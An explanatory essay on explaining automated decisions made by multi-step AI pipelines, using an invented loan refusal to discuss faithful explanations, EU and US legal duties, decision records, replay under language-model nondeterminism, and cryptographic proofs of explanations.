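# Explaining an Automated Decision to the Person It Affects

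## The steps between an application and a decision

Banks, employers and public offices use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. The person affected may want to know the reasons for the decision, and the organisation using the system often has a legal duty to give some answer. Researchers developed most of the tools for explaining these decisions for single models that take in facts about a person and return a number. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that these tools fall short in systems that work through several steps, call other software and pass results along. An explanation of any single model may leave out the step that settled the outcome.

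### An invented loan case

The following case is invented, including the applicant, the bank and all the figures.

An applicant asks a bank for a loan and declares an income of €2,600 a month. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, handles the file. It sends a request to an income-checking tool, which adds up the payments into the applicant's bank accounts. The tool misses one account and returns €1,900. A separate credit model estimates a probability of 0.18 that the applicant will default (fail to repay), which is below the bank's maximum of 0.20.

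The system then searches the bank's lending policy and finds a clause that requires refusal when repayments exceed 35% of verified income. The applicant's repayments would be €700 a month. The language model divides €700 by €1,900, gets 36.8%, and recommends refusal. With an income of €2,600, the figure would have been 26.9%, well below the limit. A reviewer at the bank confirms the refusal within seconds.

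The applicant receives a letter giving "short credit history" as the reason for the refusal. A separate program generated that reason from a breakdown of the credit model's score, in which length of credit history had done most to raise the estimated risk. The applicant's credit history is short and did raise the estimate, but the score still passed. The refusal had another cause, so ten more years of credit history would have improved the score without changing the decision.

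Some banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). At TD, a Canadian-American bank, an AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications (Crosman, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, 2026).

### The parts of the pipeline

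A pipeline is the whole sequence that produces a decision: data sources, models, rules, searches, requests to other software, and people. A component is one part of the pipeline, and its output either goes to another component or settles the decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same vocabulary for a system that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. That system's pipeline takes in a case and returns one of a short list of outcomes. Its components include models, fixed rules, a document search, a language model acting as judge, and a gate that checks the judge's verdict. The loan pipeline also has a human reviewer. The program that writes the letter is not part of the loan pipeline, because it runs only after the decision is made and cannot change it.

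The bank trained the credit model on the records of past borrowers. The model's inputs, called features, are single facts such as income, existing debt or length of credit history. Its output is a score, here an estimated probability of default. The bank then chooses a cutoff, the score at which the outcome changes. A more cautious bank with a cutoff of 0.15 would have refused this applicant on the score alone, and "short credit history" might then have been a fair reason to give.

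The decision is the outcome the person receives after every component has acted. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that refusing credit is different from predicting default. A lender may knowingly accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough, so the same score can lead to different decisions on different loans.

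The income check is a tool call, in which the language model sends a request to other software and gets an answer back. Here the answer is only a figure, with no sign that an account is missing from it. The declared income of €2,600 is still in the file, and a careful system might have compared the two figures. But the policy clause counts only verified income, so the model used the lower one.

The clause reached the language model through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and placing the passages found in the model's input. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual steps. Software cuts the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with the query, picks the few passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, and gives them to the language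 model along with the question. A rule that a programmer has written into the software runs on every application, but a retrieved rule has an effect only if the search finds it and the language model reads and applies it correctly. If the search had returned an outdated version of the policy, or a clause about another type of loan, the same applicant with the same wrong income might have got the money.

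*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) separates a recommendation, which suggests a course of action, from a decision, which changes who gets what. By that definition, the language model's output was a recommendation, and the reviewer made the decision to refuse the loan. In a few seconds, the reviewer could read "36.8%, limit 35%" and agree that the first number is larger, but would hardly have time to ask where the €1,900 came from.

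Every step after the missed account worked correctly. The search found a clause that applied, the language model did the division correctly, and the reviewer confirmed a result that followed from the figures they had. Zhu and colleagues describe this pattern in systems with many steps, where an early error may cause no visible failure when it happens but limit what every later step can get right. Someone who inspected only the component that recommended refusal would find it working properly.

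### Four things that might be explained

An applicant who asks why may be asking how the credit model works in general, why the score was 0.18, why the application was refused, or whether the refusal was justified, and each of these questions has its own answer.

A general explanation of how the model works is the same for every applicant. The bank might explain that the model gives higher default probabilities to people with low incomes or recent missed payments, and that the bank trained it on past loans. Tajouri and colleagues call this a global explanation. It can help someone judge whether a bank should use such a model at all, but an applicant may learn nothing from it about their own application.

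An explanation of one person's score is usually a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributed to the model's output for that case. Many attributions use Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors. Attributions are generally post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model has produced its output. The alternative is a model simple enough to understand directly. If a bank scores applicants by adding points from a short table, anyone with the table can see where the points came from. The breakdown behind the applicant's letter was a post-hoc feature attribution, and it may have been an excellent one.

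The refusal needs a different explanation, one without feature attribution. The income tool returned €1,900, the policy refuses loans when repayments exceed 35% of verified income, and the €700 repayment is 36.8% of €1,900. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that explaining a model's prediction and explaining a system's decision are separate tasks, since a feature can weigh heavily in the prediction and make no difference to what the system does. Credit history is such a feature here. The two explanations can differ even more in a pipeline, because the score may come from one component and the refusal from another. Chaughule and colleagues make the general point that the component that determines an outcome can differ from the one that explains it. In the loan case, the letter draws on a component whose output in effect favoured approval.

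An explanation, as Tajouri and colleagues use the word, recounts what happened, while a justification gives reasons for finding the result acceptable. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that affected people want to know both how an outcome came about and why it is right. The applicant could complain that the refusal was wrong by the bank's own policy, because the true ratio was 26.9%. The applicant could also argue that 35% is a bad limit, and could do so even if the tool had found every account. The bank might defend the limit as a protection against taking on too much debt, but even a good defence of the limit would not justify a refusal based on the wrong income.

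An accurate explanation does not make a decision right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes whether a decision-maker gave its reasons properly from whether it decided correctly. If the letter had cited the €1,900 and the 35% limit, it would have accurately explained a mistaken refusal. Explanations can also be inaccurate. Tajouri and colleagues warn that an organisation may offer reasons because the recipient will accept them. Their example is a company that filters out job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and explains this as support for the local community.

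### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. These terms help describe what is wrong with the letter. The test for faithfulness also applies to a whole pipeline, where an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing.

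"Short credit history" is a highly plausible reason, because lenders do refuse people for it and the applicant knows it is true. It may even be a faithful explanation of why the score was not lower, but it is a false explanation of the refusal. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain. A bank could test its attribution software thoroughly, find it accurate, and still send letters like this one.

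An explanation can also be plausible because someone designed it to be. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce explanations that people accept, but these may not match what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone acts on it. A judge, for example, might mistake a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least give a bank's applicant a reason to call and question it.

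Reading an explanation closely will not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

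A pipeline is in one respect easier to examine than the inside of a model, because the bank can store the tool's answer, the text of the clause, the result of the division and the reviewer's click, and look them up later. The language model is harder to examine, since the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. But the bank can run the case again with €2,600 in place of €1,900 and see whether the recommendation changes. The refusal may therefore be easier to explain faithfully than the score of 0.18, provided somebody kept the records.

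### What the person wants the explanation for

How much of this the applicant needs to know depends on why they want to know it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three purposes for an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could change to get the desired result in future.

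A sentence or two naming the limit and the income figure would be enough for the applicant to understand the decision. Contesting it means arguing that it was wrong and that the bank should reverse it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, count incorrect information about the person as a ground for reversal if correcting it would change the decision. To argue on that ground, the applicant needs the €1,900 figure. Anyone can compare it with their own bank statements and find the missing account in a few minutes, without knowing how the credit model works.

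Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as concerned with a future decision and contesting as concerned with a past one. Someone seeking recourse assumes the decision is sound and asks how to meet its requirements, whereas someone contesting it suspects an error.

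That difference matters to this applicant. The bank could truthfully advise that repayments of €665 a month, or a verified income of €2,000, would have satisfied the 35% rule, but either statement would lead a person who already earns €2,600 to try to solve a problem that does not exist. The advice implied by the actual letter is worse, because an applicant who believes it may spend several years building a longer credit history before applying again. If the income tool still misses the same account, the bank will refuse again.

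## What the law requires an explanation to describe

The reason in the bank's letter came from the credit model, but another part of the pipeline caused the refusal. Whether a bank may give such a reason depends on what the law requires it to explain: the model in general, the person's score, the decision, or the procedure that led to the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). This right applies to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract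 or consent, the person can also give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

### When a score counts as the decision

Credit agencies calculate scores and sell them to lenders, so the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

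On that view, she might have had nobody to ask. The agency would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in case C-634/21 by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

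The legal status of a score therefore depends on what the recipient does with it. In the invented loan case, the score of 0.18 is a weak candidate for an automated decision, because it passed and the bank refused the loan for another reason. The language model's recommendation is a stronger candidate, because the reviewer confirmed it within seconds. But SCHUFA was a separate company, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies when both steps happen inside one bank. It would also have to decide whether the reviewer's role counts as real human involvement.

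### CK and the €10 phone contract

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not allow her to understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing further. Vienna's City Council, which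 was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough.

CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court of Vienna. The court noticed that the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. If that was her rating, Dun & Bradstreet had explained a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

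The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

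The CJEU took a different approach, interpreting Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from the duty. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", words that do not appear in the corresponding paragraph of the provisional English judgment. But elsewhere the judgment refers to a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, so a list of data fields alone would hardly be enough.

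Some national courts had required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the overall weight of each factor, which is the same for everyone, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position in another case. Overall weights can mislead the person affected. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in the model generally, but credit history decides one person's case.

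The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it might be sufficient to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the bank could say that a verified income of €2,000 would have been enough without revealing that it had the wrong income, €1,900. An applicant who relied only on the right to an explanation might never see that figure. Under the judgment, this problem falls under a different right in Article 15, the right of access to the data themselves, which allows people to check that the data are correct.

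The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish what had happened with the two contradictory results. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could demand it under the right of access. The company would also have to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the one it had sent her. The word "actually" in the court's test comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement, because a clear and accurate account of some other calculation does not meet the test.

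A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Dun & Bradstreet's trade-secret argument therefore did not give it a general exemption. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A judge could therefore examine the comparison scores on the expert's list even if CK never saw them, though CK would then be relying on the judge to check whether the explanation was true.

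### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply on 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right to an explanation. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the lender must explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski notes that this duty has a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely", so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm the result.

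A creditworthiness assessment is broader than a score. In the loan case, it would reasonably include the income check and the comparison with the 35% limit. The reference to effects on the decision also suggests that the bank's letter was inadequate, because it named a factor in a score that the applicant had passed. Górski still finds the content of the right vague. A lender might take "logic" to mean anything from a notice that it used AI to a set of mathematical formulas.

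The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own right to an explanation. *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit assessment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

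Article 86 applies even if the decision is not fully automated. Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager reads only the first 20 applications. The employer might argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because a person made the selection. Article 86 would still require the employer to say that the ranking determined which applications the manager read. It is not clear that the employer would also have to explain how the ranking model worked internally.

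The right in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers it. That may be too broad, since the directive protects consumers, and a self-employed person borrowing for a business might still need Article 86.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should enable people to detect breaches of the Act, such as poor data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. BEUC relies on the CK judgment, which tied the content of an explanation to the rights a person needs it for. A right to complain is indeed of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. But the judgment concerned the GDPR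 and the right to contest an automated decision, and a report on the quality of the data would go far beyond the "main elements of the decision".

It is also unclear whether Article 86 can be used yet. An amending regulation in the EU's "Digital Omnibus" package took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start of the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. A job applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists. The employer could reply that the rules classifying its software as high-risk are in the postponed part, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. This dispute should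 end when those rules start to apply in December 2027.

The wider package also proposes changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Principal reasons in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or, in some cases, tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

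The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender that combines a scoring system with human judgment to take its reasons from the component that the applicant failed. If one factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. The bank's letter would break these rules, because the applicant passed the scoring stage. The commentary allows more than one method of selecting reasons that come from a score.

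A notice could accurately give the reason for refusal as "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. But the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice could omit the income figure and leave the mistake hidden.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons and must not simply choose the closest item on the sample form. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but the regulation and its commentary remained in force. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. Its November 2025 proposal had dealt with discrimination and special lending programmes and did not include changes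 to the notice rules.

The table shows how a bank might answer under each law, supposing that all of them applied to the invented refusal.

| Legal duty | What the bank must describe | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles behind an automated result | We added up the payments into your accounts, compared your repayments with that income and applied a limit of 35%. |
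| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditworthiness assessment and the effect of automated processing on the decision | Your credit score was acceptable, but our automated income check put you over the 35% limit, so we refused the loan. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | An AI system recommended refusal because repayments would be 36.8% of your verified income, and an employee confirmed it. |
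| Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Excessive obligations in relation to income. |

All of these answers are better than "short credit history", but none includes the €1,900 figure. A court might well read the European duties as requiring that figure, though the GDPR's right of access is the surest way to get it.

### Rating explanation methods against the AI Act

The statutes do not name any tools, so a bank that wants to comply has to choose them itself. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten widely used explanation methods against the Act. It first translates Article 86 into properties that an explanation should have. An explanation should include all the features that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, resist manipulation to some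 extent, and be short.

They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1, and averaged them within three groups, faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each method's total is the mean of its three group scores. SHAP, which calculates feature attributions from Shapley values, received 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, for a total of 0.80. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that accounts for the output, came second with 0.68. It received the maximum score for brevity but only 0.33 for robustness, because its rules can change from one run to the next. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build sets of rules, came third with 0.67. The same calculation also gives 0.67 for DiCE, which searches for counterfactual explanations of the kind the CJEU suggested.

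These figures are structured opinions. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and then revised all of them using the research literature. The ranking did not change when they varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that test. They say a high total does not prove compliance.

More importantly, the ratings measure how well a method describes a model, whereas Article 86 concerns the system's role in a procedure and the main elements of a decision, so even the highest-rated method in the comparison would not have prevented the bank's letter.

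### Justification and technical explanation

Górski objects to the tools themselves as a way to explain decisions to consumers. Developers created them to find faults in models, and the tools' output is a list of weights or highlighted passages that most people cannot use. A lender that sends such a list may satisfy the letter of the law while the borrower learns nothing, a result Górski calls "regulatory fiction". Górski's evidence includes earlier studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of these outputs. Those studies did not test loan applicants, but applicants would probably not find the outputs easier to understand.

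Górski proposes that lenders instead give a justification that states the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, then argues from them to the result. The proposal is modeled on court judgments, in which judges must give reasons but need not describe the brain activity behind their decisions. A judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons, and cannot just report that the expert decided. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

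The comparison works well for the form of an explanation, but less well for its content. The parties to a case can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal and have usually seen the evidence, whereas a borrower has seen neither the bank's file nor its software. The bank could write a persuasive justification for a refusal without finding out what caused it, much as Dun & Bradstreet could offer "equal weighting" to explain a score that may not have decided anything. The CJEU's test concerns what the company actually did, and establishing that usually takes some technical work.

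Górski favours a broad right that includes both justification and technical explanation. Sovrano and colleagues, working from the technical side, suggest a similar combination, in which a faithful method is the basis and its results are presented to the person as simple rules or counterfactual examples. For a pipeline, that basis would have to cover the tools and rules as well as the model. In the loan case, the justification would state the 35% limit and why the bank has it, and the technical explanation would give the €1,900 figure.

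## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

The bank can give the applicant the €1,900 figure only if it has kept that figure. Suppose the bank refused the example loan on 12 May 2026, and in October the applicant asks why. Over the summer, the bank repaired the income tool, retrained the credit model and raised the limit in its lending policy to 40%. An employee who now reruns the application gets an income of €2,600, a ratio of 26.9% and a recommendation to approve the loan. If the employee runs only the attribution software, it will list reasons for the new model's score, which the applicant never received.

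This can happen without dishonesty, but a company can also do it on purpose. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes "model swapping", where a company uses one model for its predictions and another for its explanations, or changes the model after an audit. They point out that a bank has an incentive to give an explanation nobody can contest, because an accurate one might help the applicant prove discrimination in court.

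### What the record holds

A decision record stores the inputs, versions and component outputs of one decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose something similar called "decision–action lineage". It is an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with a minimum set of fields at each stage and one entry for every handoff between AI agents. The table uses invented entries to show what the bank's record could contain.

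| Item | Entry for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Input values as used | Declared income €2,600; verified income €1,900; repayments €700 a month |
| Origin of each value | Verified income: income tool, version 3.1, which read two accounts |
| Model versions and settings | Credit model 4.2; language model release of 3 March 2026, temperature 0 |
| Prompt | Loan-review instructions, version 17, with the full text sent to the model |
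| Cutoffs | Maximum estimated probability of default: 0.20 |
| Document index | Lending policy index of 1 May 2026; the search returned clause 7.3 first |
| Component outputs | Score 0.18; ratio 36.8%; recommendation: refuse |
| Rules that fired | Clause 7.3: refuse if repayments exceed 35% of verified income |
| Human edits | Reviewer 31 confirmed the recommendation, with no changes and no comment |
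| Times | Recommendation 10:42:05; reviewer opened file 10:43:10; confirmed 10:43:16 |
| Notice | Text of the letter; attribution run on credit model 4.2 at 10:44 |

A rule fires when a case meets its condition. Software can log this automatically for a programmed rule, but for a retrieved rule like clause 7.3, the bank has to store the passage and the language model's calculation to show that the rule had any effect. The bank can run the language model again with the passage alone. To check whether the search overlooked a more suitable clause, it needs the whole collection as it stood on 12 May, which is why the index version matters.

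The bank can keep one copy of each version of the credit model and store in each applicant's record only an identifier for the version it used. The identifier has to point to a fixed version, because "current credit model" will refer to a different version after the next update.

The entry about the two accounts is the most useful one for this applicant, who has three accounts and would immediately notice the missing one. It is easy to leave out because the rest of the pipeline uses only the total.

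### Linking the items

A list of entries does not show which output went where. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording this. PROV describes the history of a piece of data as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are things such as a figure, a document or a letter. Activities are processes that use or produce entities, such as an income check. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible.

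The links have fixed names and point from a result back to its origins. In the loan case, the refusal "was generated by" the review. The review "used" the recommendation and "was associated with" the reviewer, who "acted on behalf of" the bank. The recommendation was generated by a run of the language model, which used the policy clause, the repayments and the €1,900. Other links lead from the €1,900 to the income check, and from the check to the two accounts it read.

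The letter has a separate history, which traces back to the attribution, then to the score and the credit model. That history includes neither the 35% clause nor the verified income that caused the breach. A program could detect this mismatch before the bank posts the letter.

The graph does not show how much each item mattered. If the language model's input contained the score of 0.18 as well as the income, the graph records both as used in the same way, and both have a path to the refusal. The missing account is also hard to spot because an account that nobody read has no node. To find it, the bank would have to compare the graph with a list of the applicant's accounts.

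PROV predates language-model agents and has no specific types for prompts or tool calls. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), by Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, adds them. It treats prompts and model responses as entities, and model runs and tool calls as activities, so an agent's steps fit into the same graph as the rest of the workflow. They developed it for scientific computing, to trace a wrong result back to the step that introduced it, but a lender faces much the same problem.

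### Replaying a decision

A replay runs the pipeline again from the decision record. The bank first freezes the record by making a copy that nobody can change, then loads the recorded versions into an isolated copy of the pipeline. Without isolation, a replay might send the applicant a second letter or register another credit enquiry. At this stage, the replay should also use the income tool's stored answer instead of running the tool again, because a new call would reach the repaired tool and this month's bank transactions.

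The bank then reruns the case with nothing altered and compares each component's output with the recorded one, in order. Suppose the ratio again comes out at 36.8% but the score is 0.21 instead of 0.18. The bank may have loaded the wrong version of the credit model, or the record may lack one of the model's inputs. The bank has to find the cause before going further, since the same fault could cause any later difference.

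Once the unaltered replay matches the record, the bank changes only the income figure, from €1,900 to €2,600. It keeps the earlier steps in the pipeline as recorded and reruns the later ones. The ratio falls to 26.9%. If the language model now recommends approval, the income figure made the difference. The same technique can help estimate how much each component influenced an outcome.

If the credit model also uses verified income, correcting the figure changes the score as well as the ratio. The bank can then run the case again with the score held at 0.18 to see whether the corrected ratio alone changes the result.

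Software cannot reproduce the reviewer's judgment. The bank could ask the same person to review the corrected file, but by then they would probably know that someone had complained. A careful explanation would therefore state only that the recommendation would have changed. It would note that the reviewer spent six seconds on the file, as a reason to think the decision would have followed the recommendation.

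### When the language model gives a different answer

Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its original output, even when the record is complete. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time.

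Running a language model again on the same input often does not reproduce the same text, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models perform a huge number of such additions at much higher precision, so the differences are tiny. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can determine which one is chosen, and the text may then continue quite differently.

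The order of the additions varies because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the software may split up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. A prompt sent when the server is busy can therefore produce a different answer from the same prompt sent when it is quiet. Other users' traffic causes this difference, so the bank could store everything about its own request and still have no record of the cause.

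In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

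They then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But the new calculations were slower, and in a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon afterwards reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version.

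A bank that runs its own language model can make its replays repeatable if it accepts slower processing from the start and keeps the same software and type of chip. It cannot apply these measures later to a decision it made without them. A bank that rents the model from another company depends on what that company offers, and the company may withdraw the version the bank used. The bank would then have only the stored output for the language model's step, although it could still replay the other steps.

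When replays of the same case give different results, a single rerun proves little. The bank can run both the original case and the corrected one many times and report the counts. The model might recommend refusal in 47 of 50 runs of the original and referral to a specialist in the other three, but approval in all 50 runs with the corrected income. Those counts would clearly show that the income affects the recommendation, even though the model is not fully consistent.

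If 50 replays of a decision all give the same result, the chance *p* of a different result on another run could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no different result in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. The limit applies only if the replays ran under conditions like those on the day of the decision.

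The report should also separate differences in wording from differences in the recommendation, since only a different recommendation could have changed what happened to the applicant. The recorded output is still the one the reviewer saw. If the record shows a refusal but nearly every replay recommends approval, the record may be incomplete or the applicant may have received an unusual output by chance. Either way, the bank has good reason to reconsider the decision.

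### Proving that the explanation came from the right model

The applicant has to trust the bank's account of all this. The bank will usually refuse to hand over its credit model for checking, and one person cannot collect enough scores and explanations from other customers to test whether they are consistent. Yadav and colleagues use two cryptographic techniques to reduce the trust required.

A commitment lets the bank fix its model in advance without revealing it. The bank computes a short string from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and publishes the string before any applications arrive. Nobody can learn anything about the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later find other weights that match it.

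A zero-knowledge proof then lets the bank show that it carried out a particular calculation correctly with those weights, without revealing them. The applicant's software checks the proof, and a bank that used a different model or altered the result would have a negligible chance of passing.

The calculation in *ExpProof* is an explanation method called LIME. It creates many slightly altered versions of a person's case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If *f* is the model, *zᵢ* an altered case and *πᵢ* a weight that is larger for cases closer to the original, LIME looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise

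Σ *πᵢ* (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w* · *zᵢ*)² + ‖*w*‖₁

The last term, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, pushes unimportant ones towards zero. The largest remaining coefficients are the explanation.

LIME picks the altered cases at random, so a dishonest bank could repeat the process until the reasons looked harmless. *ExpProof* prevents this by having the bank commit to one random number in advance and the customer send another. The sum of the two determines the altered cases, so neither side can choose them. The proof checks that the coefficients are a good enough solution, which is faster than finding them again.

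Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks and random forests (models that combine many decision trees) with three standard datasets. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. An applicant would therefore need little time or storage to check a proof. At the maximum time, a bank issuing 1,000 refusals a day would need 25 hours of server time to produce the proofs, so it would need a second server or a faster method. The models tested were also much simpler than the language model in the loan pipeline.

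A valid proof does not show that the inputs were true, so an explanation calculated from an incorrect income of €1,900 would pass. It also does not show that LIME's simple sum describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues note that LIME can fail when a person is far from the point where the outcome changes, because all the altered cases may get the same outcome, leaving the explanation empty. Their variant, BorderLIME, first searches for a nearby case with the opposite outcome and explains the model's behaviour there.

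In the loan case, the bank could attach a valid proof to its letter and still give the wrong reason, because the proof does not address the 35% rule.

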